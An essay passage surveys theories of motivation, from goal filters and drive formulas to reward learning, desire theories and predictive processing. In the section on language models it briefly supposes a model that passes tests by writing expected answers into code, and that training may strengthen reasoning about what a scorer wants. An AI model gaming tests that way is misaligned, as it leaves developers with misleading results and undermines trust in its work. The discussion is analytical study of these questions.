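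Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) developed the idea in detail in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*. They began with many of Simon's assumptions but stated explicitly that people have many independent sources of motivation, so no single top-level goal can explain what they do. Such a mind continually produces more goals than it can think about. Assessing each one properly would use up the attention that the current task needs, so the mind has to choose which goals to consider before it has assessed them.

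Their solution is a quick, rough estimate of how important and urgent a goal is, which they call its insistence. A filter blocks goals whose insistence falls below a threshold, and the threshold rises when the agent is doing something important. Because the estimate is rough, the filter makes mistakes. A trivial worry with high insistence can keep passing the filter even though the person has decided to ignore it, and an important goal with low insistence may never be considered.

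Goals that pass the filter can get a fuller assessment. Beaudoin and Sloman separate importance from urgency and distinguish kinds of urgency. At a quarter to five, someone who wants the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes before the goal becomes impossible. A student who loses five points for each day that a paper is late faces a penalty that grows gradually. Urgency can also rise and fall, as the urgency of planting seeds does with the seasons.

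This would break the tie between thirst and hunger at hour 20. Suppose that harm begins at 30 units for both. Thirst will reach that level in two hours and hunger in five, so the person should normally drink first. But if food is nearby and water is an hour's walk away, eating first delays drinking very little. Simon's thresholds would need this extra information about time and delay to give the same answer.

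Beaudoin and Sloman doubt that agents can rank all their goals on one scale. One goal may serve your health and another your friendships, with no common measure between them. They add that a single scale would make preferences transitive, so that anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would prefer A to C. They think people's choices break this rule. Franklin and Ramamurthy, who work on a cognitive architecture called LIDA, take nearly the opposite view. In their account, agents use values to choose between motivations, and emotions provide "a common currency for values".

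Inconsistent choices are weaker evidence against a single scale than Beaudoin and Sloman suggest, since an agent that scores its options on one scale will also choose inconsistently if the scores shift with the circumstances. Their example of a committee member who refuses to tolerate unjustified discrimination is a better argument. He opposes a proposal when he recognises such discrimination in it. We could describe his principle as an enormous number that outweighs the others, but we can explain his opposition without the number.

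To test their ideas, Beaudoin and Sloman designed a simulated nursery in which a robot nursemaid looks after robot babies. The babies fall into ditches, run down their batteries, get sick, and hit one another when a room gets crowded. The nursemaid acts through simple robot nannies, most of which can carry only one baby at a time. It cannot respond to every problem, so it has to decide which ones deserve thought.

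The nursery is a demanding test of scheduling but a weaker test of independent motives, because the designers assigned the nursemaid the role of keeping as many babies well as possible. A critic could treat every alarm as part of that one aim, like the criteria in the chess program. Beaudoin was still implementing the model at the time of writing, so the paper describes a design but reports no results.

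The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner started from a set of distinct needs. In his PSI theory, each need works like a tank that drains over time, and the gap between its actual level and its proper level creates an urge. The needs include food, water and freedom from damage, as well as affiliation with others, certainty about the surroundings and competence in dealing with them. The theory therefore treats curiosity as a motive as basic as thirst. An agent that has eaten and drunk enough may still explore a strange room because it is uncertain about what is inside. Joscha Bach later implemented the theory in a software architecture called MicroPsi.

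PSI also addresses dithering between motives. An agent that always pursues its strongest urge could exhaust itself between a well and a fruit tree, turning around each time hunger or thirst became slightly stronger than the other. PSI gives the motive already in control a bonus, so a rival must be stronger by some margin to replace it. The size of the bonus can change along with general settings such as the agent's level of arousal and how finely it perceives and plans. Dörner and Bach understand emotions largely as patterns in these settings, which is closer to Oatley and Johnson-Laird's modes than to Simon's interrupts.

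### Drives in CLARION

CLARION, which the cognitive scientist Ron Sun developed, is a cognitive architecture, meaning a design for the general machinery of a mind on which researchers build models of particular tasks. It gives each drive a strength by an explicit formula. In the version that Brooks, Wilson and Sun, in *The Effects of Performance Motivation*, use, the strength of drive i is

dsᵢ = αᵢ × stimulusᵢ × deficitᵢ + βᵢ

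Here the stimulus is how strongly the present situation bears on the drive, and the deficit is how far the agent perceives itself to be from having enough. The gain αᵢ sets how sensitive the agent is, and βᵢ is a baseline. The drive strengths, weighted by relevance, then determine the goal strengths.

In an invented example, hunger has a gain of 1 and a baseline of 0.1, and a plate of food provides a stimulus of 0.8. If the deficit is 0.5, the drive has a strength of 0.5. After a large meal the deficit is zero, and the same plate leaves the drive at its baseline of 0.1. In Simon's scheme, hunger depended only on time without food, so the sight of a plate did not affect it.

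Because the formula multiplies by the stimulus, a starving agent's hunger falls to the baseline if no food is in sight and the stimulus is zero, just when the agent most needs to look for food. A modeller can avoid this by counting memories or bodily signals as part of the stimulus, but the formula doesn't specify what to count.

Brooks and colleagues applied CLARION to a 1989 experiment by the psychologists Kanfer and Ackerman. Participants played air traffic controllers, moving planes down through three holding levels and landing them on a runway suited to the wind and weather. They gained 50 points for each landing and lost 100 for each crash. The experimenters told some participants to do their best and others to score 2,200 points, a target they expected only about 10% of people could reach. Among people who had practised the keystrokes but not studied the rules, those given the target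 landed fewer planes than those told to do their best, in both the high-ability and low-ability groups.

Their explanation is that a hard target makes people anxious if they doubt they can reach it, and anxiety makes them rely more on deliberate rules. But this task rewards a feel for the situation, which people pick up by practice. CLARION can represent both because it has explicit rules and a neural network that learns from experience. In the simulation, with twenty agents in each condition, agents without a target chose from the explicit rules 5% of the time, and agents with a hard target did so 20% of the time. The agents with the target landed fewer planes, as the people had.

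The match with human data is only qualitative, because Brooks and colleagues no longer had the original data for a detailed comparison. The human participants learned faster than the agents in the early trials. The agents landed comparable numbers of planes only because the researchers kept training the network between trials, using five times as many randomly drawn examples as it had received in the trial.

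A bigger problem with using the result as evidence about motivation is that the simulation did not use the drive formula. The researchers entered the 5% and the 20% by hand, since the effects of the drives would have been constant within each condition. The simulation therefore supports the idea that too much deliberate control can slow learning on this task, but it does not test whether a drive would produce that much control. In the grip experiment, the link from value to effort seemed to have failed in the patients, whereas in this simulation the researchers supplied the corresponding link themselves.

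### Where new goals come from

By 2020, models had many more working parts than Simon's, but O'Reilly, who built some of them, thought they still did not capture human motivation. In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), he objected that the most widely used models have a single overriding goal, to collect as much reward as possible. Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, had likewise distinguished motives that depend on reward from motives that come from how a mind is built.

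O'Reilly divides a goal into parts that different areas of the frontal cortex handle. One represents the outcome, such as food, water or company. Another represents a plan for getting it, and a third weighs the value of the outcome against the effort and other drawbacks of that plan. These parts influence one another until they settle on a combination that fits together.

He and his colleagues built a simulated rat called Emery to demonstrate the process. Emery forages in a maze with four places that offer meat, water, sugar or vegetables. On each run it lacks two things, perhaps water and the vitamins in vegetables. The meat may be rotten and the vegetables bitter. The rat's simulated brain areas settle on the target that best fits its needs and what it has learned about each place. The model then keeps that goal while the rat approaches.

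O'Reilly thinks that people value things differently before and after they commit to a goal. Once they have started, they focus on the goal and find it unpleasant to give up, even if the outcome no longer seems worth much. It therefore makes sense to be cautious about starting, which is how he explains procrastination. People put off their taxes, find that the job wasn't so bad once they began, and put them off again the next year. A model with one fixed set of values would not behave like this. PSI's bonus for the active motive captures part of the effect, but O'Reilly wants models that also have something like frustration when they are stuck and satisfaction when they succeed, to keep them moving from one goal to the next.

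In his account, the cortex proposes a goal and the basal ganglia approve or reject it. After a rejection, the cortex proposes another. This fits the patients with auto-activation deficit fairly well, since a person whose damaged basal ganglia can't approve any goal could still form plans but never begin one.

He acknowledges that models need some way to detect when a goal is complete, and that it isn't obvious whether this happens at the first sight of food, the first taste or the end of the meal. He adds that nobody has shown in detail how something as abstract as money comes to engage the brain systems that respond to food and water, and that many models choose from a short list of goals written by the modeller. Emery, for example, can learn which corner has the sugar but can't acquire a fifth goal.

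People often acquire new motives. Someone who has never thought about orchids may spend most of her weekends on them five years later. Simon's system allows some learning of this general kind, since new stimuli can gain the power to interrupt and old ones can lose it. But in his theory, learning changes what triggers a response and how good the response is, and he does not explain how a new need could be added to the list. Acquiring new needs was a large part of what Neisser meant by growth, which Simon had left for another paper.

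O'Reilly starts from the view that human goals are not arbitrary, because core biological needs ultimately drive them. The orchids might then motivate someone because they bring company or a sense of competence. But he also mentions people who take their own lives and voters who disregard their own economic interests, as signs of how far motivation can depart from survival or gain. A theorist can always name some basic need behind such cases, though with a long enough list of needs the explanation would fit any behaviour. O'Reilly describes the ultimate challenge as understanding how an "arbitrary" pattern of neural activity comes to motivate a person.

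## Is a reward signal a motive?

Theories of reward learning are meant to explain how something as arbitrary as money or an orchid comes to motivate anyone. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and changes its behavior to collect more reward over time. Things that had no value to it at first can gain value because they lead to reward. Engineers use the method to train programs that play games, and neuroscientists use much the same mathematics to model learning in animals. If reward is a motive, many machines already have motives and the modest objection is out of date.

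### How a reward teaches

At each step the learner is in some state, meaning its situation as far as it can observe. It takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible in the long run, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if two steps away.

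The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect from there on. A square beside the exit of a maze may give no reward itself, but it has a high value because the exit is near. The learner has to estimate values from experience, and it does so with the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the estimated value of the state the learner has just left, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the state it has just entered. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than estimated, so the learner raises V(s) by a fraction of δ.

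A monkey experiment published by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in 1992 shows the same pattern in a brain. As Pober (2024) describes it in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, a monkey received apple juice if it pressed the left of two levers after a light blinked. In early trials, the monkey's dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkey had learned the task, they fired when the light blinked and no longer responded to the juice.

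An invented example shows how the formula produces this. The juice is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, both values start at zero, and the learner corrects each value by half the error.

| Trial | Error on going from light to lever | Error when the juice arrives | New value of the light | New value of pressing the lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
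| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

By the second trial the light has some value, although no juice has come directly after it. After many trials, pressing the lever is worth almost 1 and the light almost 0.9, and both prediction errors are close to zero. Only the light still surprises the monkey, which can't tell when it will come on. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015), Schultz reports that dopamine neurons carry prediction errors of this kind. Berridge, who connects dopamine with "wanting", interprets the evidence differently.

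This at least outlines an answer about money, since money reliably comes before food, warmth and much else. But the algorithm also needs a rule for turning values into actions, such as "usually take the action with the highest estimated value". That rule closes the gap between knowing and doing that Guthrie complained about, but only because a programmer wrote it in. The patients in the grip experiment sweated at the sight of larger sums without squeezing harder for them, and a standard reward learner can't fail in this way unless somebody changes the rule.

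### What does a trained system aim at?

It is easy to assume that a system trained on reward must be after reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is usually a mistake. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine its behaviour) directly after it acts. In the simplest version:

change in weights = α × R × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

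where α is the step size and R is the total reward that followed the action. The reward is a multiplier in the update, and the network need not receive it as an input at all.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens whatever processing got the rubbish into the bin, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot later works out that the button produces the reward, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any processing aimed at the button. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without reward, and he doubts that this kind of training will generally produce one.

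Training that selects for high reward does not necessarily produce a system that seeks reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but as Turner points out, it did not produce animals that aim to do so. Selecting for reward also equally favors systems that seek anything that always accompanies it. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training will not favor a robot that seeks reward over one that seeks red things.

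Knowing how someone trained a system is not enough to know what it aims at. This seems right to me, but only as a negative point.

The claim is weaker as a prediction about future systems, because a learner that models its surroundings and searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward does aim at predicted reward in a fairly literal sense. A LessWrong post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer gwern as holding that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner allows that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

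A trained system can also act when no reward arrives. Engineers often stop training a network once it plays well enough and then run it with its weights fixed. It goes on winning games, although the score no longer changes it. If a motive is what makes a system start acting and keep at it, reward can't be the motive of a system that runs without any. Reward explains how the network acquired its dispositions, and those dispositions, together with the present situation, explain what it does now.

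Reward signals seem to work differently in animals. The dopamine-deficient mice ate enough only while their L-DOPA lasted. If dopamine only served learning, they should have carried on with whatever they had already learned after losing it, as the fixed network does. Some of this is an effect on movement, but the brain's reward signal probably also affects present action in a way that the update formula leaves out.

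### Language models with fixed weights

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement. The model writes a response, a person or program scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the public uses the model, its weights normally stay fixed. A user's praise reaches it as more text, which is not a reward in the technical sense, although the company may later train on the conversation.

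So a model in ordinary use isn't receiving reward while it answers. It may still have learned to aim at something, but we can't tell what from the scores, because being helpful, sounding helpful and pleasing the scorer would often have earned the same score, much as reward and redness went together for the robot. Suppose a model gets a program through its tests by writing the expected answers into the code. Its developers didn't intend it to score well this way, but it could be acting from a habit of making tests pass, without any concern for the score.

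Turner had not yet analysed reinforcement that starts from a pretrained language model, and his argument looks weaker there. The rubbish robot had no processing about reward that training could strengthen. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, examiners and training before it receives its first score, so reinforcement could strengthen reasoning about what the scorer wants.

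### Reward as the reduction of a drive

In the examples so far, someone simply assigned a number to the value of juice or a full bin. According to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, the vast majority of reward-learning theories don't address the bodily origins of reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, point out that this risks making the theory circular, since animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. They avoid this circularity by defining reward in terms of homeostasis, the process that keeps internal conditions within limits.

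They describe the body by a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with an ideal level h*, its setpoint. The drive D measures how far the body is from its setpoints, and the reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(before) − D(after)

The constants n and m control the shape of the drive, and Keramati and Gutkin require n to be larger than m and m larger than 1. With n = 4, m = 2 and food as the only need, the drive is the square of the deficit. Two units of food then give an animal with a deficit of 10 a reward of 36, because the drive falls from 100 to 64. At a deficit of 3, the reward is 8, because the drive falls from 9 to 1. If the animal has no deficit, the same food takes it past its setpoint, so the drive rises from 0 to 4 and the reward is −4.

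Needs also interfere with one another. If the animal with a food deficit of 3 also has a water deficit of 10, its drive is √(3⁴ + 10⁴), or about 100.4, and the two units of food reduce it only to about 100.0. The reward for the meal falls from 8 to about 0.4, so a very thirsty animal has little reason to eat. In Simon's scheme, thirst could interrupt a meal but did not change how attractive the food was.

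Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that seeks as much discounted reward as possible thereby keeps its body as stable as possible. If time moves in steps, the proof takes one line. Replace each reward by the difference between two drives, collect the terms, and the total becomes

Σ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the only way to increase the left side is to reduce the discounted sum of later drives on the right.

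The result holds only if the discount factor is below 1. Suppose an animal with a food deficit of 3 has to run, which uses 3 units, and can eat a meal that supplies 3. If it eats first, its rewards are 9 and −9. If it runs first, the deficit rises to 6 and then returns to 3, so the rewards are −27 and 27. Without discounting, both totals are zero and the animal would be indifferent between the two orders. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating first totals 0.9 and running first totals −2.7. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will prefer the order that relieves the deficit first.

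The theory accounts for some facts that Hull's older theory of drives could not explain. In one experiment, animals saw a signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Hull's drives respond only to existing needs, but the simulated agents of Keramati and Gutkin learned to warm up early because doing so kept their temperature closer to the setpoint over the whole day. The agents could only warm up or do nothing, so the simulation shows that warming up early is beneficial, but not how an animal would discover it.

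In another experiment, thirsty animals could peck a key that delivered water either into the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Only the animals that got water in the mouth learned to peck, although water relieves thirst by either route. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain estimates the coming relief from taste and texture and uses that estimate as the reward. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain why animals work for saccharin. To model overeating, they add a term for very tasty food that doesn't depend on need. This works in simulation, but it means accepting that some rewards don't come from deficits.

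This answers much of the modest objection, because the state of the body determines what the learner seeks, and the learner comes to seek whatever predicts food as well as food itself. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses deep neural networks to apply the same principle to eating.

### Curiosity and "intrinsic" reward

Some games give points so rarely that a learner moving at random may never earn one. Engineers can then add a reward for curiosity. In a common version, the learner predicts what it will observe next, and the size of its mistake is the reward. A robot that has never opened a certain door can't predict what is behind it, so it earns a reward for opening the door. After ten visits the robot predicts the room quite well, opening the door earns almost no reward, and the robot tries somewhere else.

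Rewarding a robot for its prediction errors has a well-known flaw. The robot could collect reward forever by watching static on a badly tuned television, because static is random and cannot be predicted. Rewarding the robot for reducing its errors fixes this. If its error about a new room falls from 10 to 6, it receives a reward of 4, but its error about the static stays at 10, so it receives nothing for watching.

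Engineers call curiosity rewards intrinsic because the learner computes them from its own predictions instead of taking them from the game's score. By that standard, the drive reductions in Keramati and Gutkin's model are intrinsic too. Psychologists, however, call motivation intrinsic when someone does a thing for its own sake, and they usually treat working for food as a typical case of extrinsic motivation. The curiosity reward is hard to classify by their definition. The engineers may want exploration only as a way of finding points, but within the learner the bonus is not a means to points, because the algorithm adds both to the same total.

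An intrinsic reward doesn't have to originate with the learner in either sense. Somebody wrote the curiosity formula and decided how many points a surprise is worth. The program meets part of Neisser's complaint, since it can explore without a task and spend time in rooms that nobody specified. But this kind of curiosity fades as the thing being explored becomes predictable, while people who grow orchids often become more interested as they learn more.

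### Do reward learners have goals?

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement have goals and that ordinary image classifiers do not. Butlin's example of a classifier is AlexNet, which sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training it labels a picture, receives the correct label and adjusts its weights, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, makes moves that do affect what comes next. A move may score nothing but lead to a position from which high scores are possible. The prediction error passes credit back along the sequence of moves, so DQN comes to make moves because of what they make possible later.

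Butlin holds that a system has goals if it learned in this way, from how its outputs affect its later inputs and its success over a whole episode. A network that learned only to copy DQN's moves could play identically but would have no goals by this definition. DQN keeps its goals after engineers freeze its weights, because that learning history still explains its moves. On a looser definition, a goal is any state of affairs that organises behaviour, and the copy has one too, since it would respond to a blocked path just as DQN does. Butlin doesn't offer his definition as an account of what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

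Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict text are agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. His test is harder to apply to models trained by reinforcement. If a whole response counts as one output and the exchange then ends, the training resembles a row of slot machines whose payouts don't depend on earlier choices, and Butlin says systems for such problems are not generally agents. If each word counts as an output, the model seems to pass, because the early words change the input for the later ones and the score comes at the end. A language-model agent trained by reinforcement on long tasks with tools passes more clearly.

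Other definitions classify the machines differently. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that learners that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agency. This definition would probably exclude DQN, which estimates how good each move is without representing what the move leads to. It might include a chess program that searches ahead by rules its programmers wrote, but Butlin would exclude that program because it has not learned.

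### From goals to desires

According to Timothy Schroeder's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. Schroeder looked for whatever in the brain causes the actions, pleasures and shifts of attention that people associate with desire. He concluded that the common cause is the reward system, and that its output is a form of unconscious learning. Fred Dretske had earlier proposed that desires determine what drives such learning, but he did not develop this into a complete theory of desire.

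An example from the philosopher Warren Quinn shows the appeal of the theory that Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly. Quinn imagined a man who switches on every radio he sees, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. If a desire is just a disposition to act, the man desires that radios be on, which sounds wrong. On Schroeder and Arpaly's theory, he has no such desire, provided that his brain doesn't treat a playing radio as a reward.

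Pober accepts that desires belong to the reward system but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of it. A man who loved a chocolate bar as a child buys one years later. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Since the bar gave him no reward, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that he did not desire it. They could reply that he desired a remembered taste and wrongly believed that the bar would supply it. Pober grants that this is possible but thinks it attributes the wrong desire to the man.

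Pober's better argument is about timing. A desire has to move people before they get what they want, but the brain can only register a reward once it arrives. He therefore identifies desire with the expectation of reward. This fits the mathematics well, because a learner chooses its next action by estimated value, and the reward that follows only corrects the estimate.

On either version, there is a fairly good case that DQN has desires while it is learning, if we allow that it represents the score. Once its weights are fixed, nothing drives learning any more, so on Schroeder's theory its desires disappear, although it plays exactly as before. Pober can say that DQN still predicts reward for each move, but he too defines the underlying state by its role in producing learning signals. A language model in ordinary use often lacks even these predictions, because developers usually leave out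 the part that estimated value during training, if there was one. Many people will take this disappearance of desires as a reason to doubt the theory. If an injury ended all reward learning in a woman's brain but changed nothing else, she would presumably still want a drink when she was thirsty.

### Who chose the reward?

DQN's designers used the game score as its reward. A critic can say that the program learned better means to an end that somebody else had supplied, just as the General Problem Solver searched for a battery to meet a goal it had been given.

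The comparison isn't exact, because a reward is not a description of a goal. If Turner is right, a network may end up with an aim that nobody chose. People who write reward functions also mix up their own ends and means, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. A parent who wants a child at school might reward a robot for repairing the car. The robot could then learn to repair cars as an end in itself and carry on during the school holidays, although the parent only wanted a working car to get the child to school. Still, an aim that nobody intended is not automatically the machine's own, since a typing error could also have given the General Problem Solver a goal that nobody wanted.

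Animals, like programmed agents, do not choose their rewards. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution fixes the setpoints and the shape of the drive. If a reward could not be a motive because something outside the agent set it, hunger would not be a motive either. A critic who rejects programmed rewards for this reason therefore needs to identify a relevant difference between natural selection and a programmer.

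A better argument for the strong objection is that adding 100 to every reward in a task that never ends does not change which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, it adds 1,000 to the discounted total for every policy. A learner whose rewards run from −1 to 0 should therefore end up behaving like one whose rewards run from 99 to 100, and nothing in their behaviour would show that one of them was doing badly. A defender can reply that people also get used to good and bad fortune, and respond mostly to changes. But a person with a constant toothache is worse off than one without, even if both make the same choices.

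### Goals before rewards

O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, complain that reward learning treats the organism as a "purely reactive recipient of rewards and punishments". On this account, a stimulus triggers an action, and the reward strengthens the connection between them. But people mostly choose actions to bring about something they already want. O'Reilly and colleagues suspect that laboratory practice has hidden this, because experimenters try hard to remove subjects' own goals and impose new ones.

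They extend the complaint to learners that plan. A planner with three options at each of ten steps would have to imagine 59,049 sequences to cover every course of action from the present. Working backward from the goal is usually easier, as it was in means-ends analysis. For O'Reilly and colleagues, a goal includes perceptible signs of progress as well as the outcome and plan in O'Reilly's later account. They think the brain always needs at least one active goal and that having none is unpleasant, which is why children get agitated when they have nothing particular to do. Progress itself releases dopamine, so a game of solitaire can hold someone's attention for hours even though winning is worth nothing.

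DQN can give up points now for more points later, so it is not purely reactive. Engineers can also include a goal in a learner's input and reward the learner for reaching whichever goal they supply. But the usual algorithms lack commitment. They compare the available actions afresh at each step, and an action gains no value from continuing what the learner was already doing. A motive should also explain why a system keeps at its goal, and estimated value explains this only as long as the estimates happen to favour that goal.

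An engineer could add a reward for progress towards the active goal, and O'Reilly and colleagues propose something similar for the brain. Their theory still uses dopamine to reinforce actions. Past rewards help determine which goals a person takes up, and the current goal helps determine what is rewarding. A newborn baby has no past rewards and no plans to make progress on, so something else has to start the process. For a hungry baby, that could be a drive of the kind Keramati and Gutkin describe.

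## Can prediction alone explain why anyone acts?

A reward learner needs a measure of how good an outcome is. Supporters of predictive processing, a theory of the brain, think that people may not need one. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals its senses will send and tries to keep the errors small. The theory's most ambitious supporters want to explain perception, learning, movement and motivation by this principle alone. If they are right, minds don't have the part that the modest objection requires.

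### How a prediction could move an arm

A woman who expects her living room to be warm but finds it cold can remove the error by changing her expectation or by turning on the heating to make it true. Philosophers often use this difference to separate beliefs from desires. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, while a desire that doesn't match gives its owner a reason to change the world.

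*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes an "optimistic" version of the theory, in which a single kind of state both represents the world and motivates action. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations that a raised arm would produce. The prediction is false at first, and reflexes contract the muscles until it comes true. The philosopher Andy Clark extends this idea to desire. According to *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020), he treats a desire for a glass of water as a prediction that one is drinking it now, and drinking removes the prediction error.

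But a thirsty person could also remove the error by dropping the prediction. The usual explanation of why she drinks instead is precision, the weight that the brain gives to a prediction or a signal. In the simplest case, the brain's estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (P₁ × prediction + P₂ × signal) / (P₁ + P₂)

where P₁ is the precision of the prediction and P₂ that of the signal. In an invented example, fullness runs from 0 to 10, the brain predicts 8, and the stomach signals 2. If both have the same precision, the estimate is 5. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the signal, the estimate is 7.4, far above what the stomach signals. The prediction hardly moves, so the only way left to close the gap is to eat.

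Many of the theory's supporters hold that what we perceive is the brain's best current estimate. The hungry person in the example would then perceive herself as fairly full, and that perception would make her eat. In a note to *What do predictive coders want?*, the philosopher Colin Klein writes that the theory, taken literally, would mean that we act because we hallucinate the goal, which he calls absurd (Klein, 2018). He thinks it makes more sense for the brain to predict actions, so that it can represent both the problem and its progress accurately.

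### Why not stay in a dark room?

In 1992 the mathematician David Mumford compared a brain that predicted the world perfectly to one in nirvana, where nothing surprises it. Critics have since turned his observation into the objection that, if people aim only to avoid prediction errors, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Clark, who is sympathetic to the theory, described the worry in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) that we would be attracted to corners where our "sad, simple predictions – of darkness and silence and lack of food" all come true.

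Hunger would drive most people out of the room, but it is hard to see why it would drive out someone who only wants to predict correctly, since getting hungrier would confirm what that person predicted. Sun and Firestone quote Klein's prediction of what would happen if he lay there with his eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

The best-known reply comes from Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which they wrote as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind much of the mathematics, takes the part of the physicist. He argues that the objection confuses a monotonous signal with an unsurprising one. Surprise in the technical sense depends on the model that the creature brings with it:

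surprise = −ln P(sensation, given the model)

Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 0.01 to sitting in the dark at noon. Her surprise is then 4.6, however dull the room. A cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of only 0.1. Friston compares the person to someone who turns up for a football match and finds the ground empty. An empty pitch is a simple sight, but the person did not expect it.

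The model that generates a person's predictions comes from evolution and learning. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of "prior beliefs" that natural selection could have built in. On this account, people leave a dark room because they expect to have food, water and warmth.

This does explain why they would leave the room, but it uses "expect" in two senses. The person in the dark expects to be hungry in an hour, meaning she thinks this is likely. She also expects to be fed, meaning her body is set up for it. Friston's reply depends on the second sense, although Klein's objection was about the first.

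Christopher Thornton, who plays the information theorist, is still unconvinced at the end of the dialogue. He imagines four robots that film football matches and always act to reduce their surprise, but calculate probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another finds blobs normal and does nothing. A third dislikes plain pink and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth realises that the blob is an elephant and flees. All four have reduced their surprise, so we can hardly predict from the principle what any of them will do.

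Clark replies that natural selection would narrow the choice, since robots that calculate surprise badly would not survive. Friston accepts that part of the principle is true by definition, and compares it to saying that the fittest creatures are those that survive. He says it is "not a mechanism or magic recipe for life". This is a reasonable defence of a very general principle, but it concedes much of the critics' point about motivation, because they were asking for a mechanism.

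### Is the reply empty?

Sun and Firestone compare the reply to one the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave in defence of his view that reinforcement explains behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and play music alone, although nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that if doing what one likes counts as reinforcement, calling it reinforcement doesn't explain why people do it.

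Sun and Firestone think that self-prediction has the same weakness. A theorist could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good. Either people don't make these predictions, and the theory is false, or the theorist can invent a prediction to explain any behaviour.

The comparison is fair for charity but less so for warmth. Physiologists can measure the temperature a person's body works to maintain without looking at whether the person leaves cold rooms. A theorist can use that measurement to predict when people will leave, and the prediction could be wrong. Nobody has measured an expectation to give to charity independently of whether people give.

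Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied the same year in *Controlled Optimism* (2020). They argue that "we give because we want to be charitable" doesn't explain much either. They also insist that their theory is testable, because once someone specifies the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from its attempt to reduce error over the long term. But they don't work through a case, and Thornton thought a theorist could choose those initial expectations too freely.

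### Thirst, fasting and optimism

A prediction has to resist evidence to drive action. Otherwise, after a few hours without a drink, a thirsty person could conclude that she is not someone who drinks when thirsty. But Klein argues that it can't resist all evidence. People who learn that the water is contaminated don't drink it, and people who are fasting don't drink either. A modeller could write the exceptions into the prediction ("I drink when I'm thirsty, unless the water is unsafe or today is a fast"), but nobody is born knowing about fasts, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. If desires are separate from beliefs, the case of the contaminated water is easy to explain, because the thirsty person can stop wanting that water without changing her other beliefs.

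Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that precision can change. A hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have more precision than the expectation of food. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths may work to make it true, but if the results are bad enough, she gives up the prediction. Her goal has then become an ordinary belief about herself. Some predictions have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and friends. Van de Cruys and colleagues therefore see no essential difference between a goal and a prediction.

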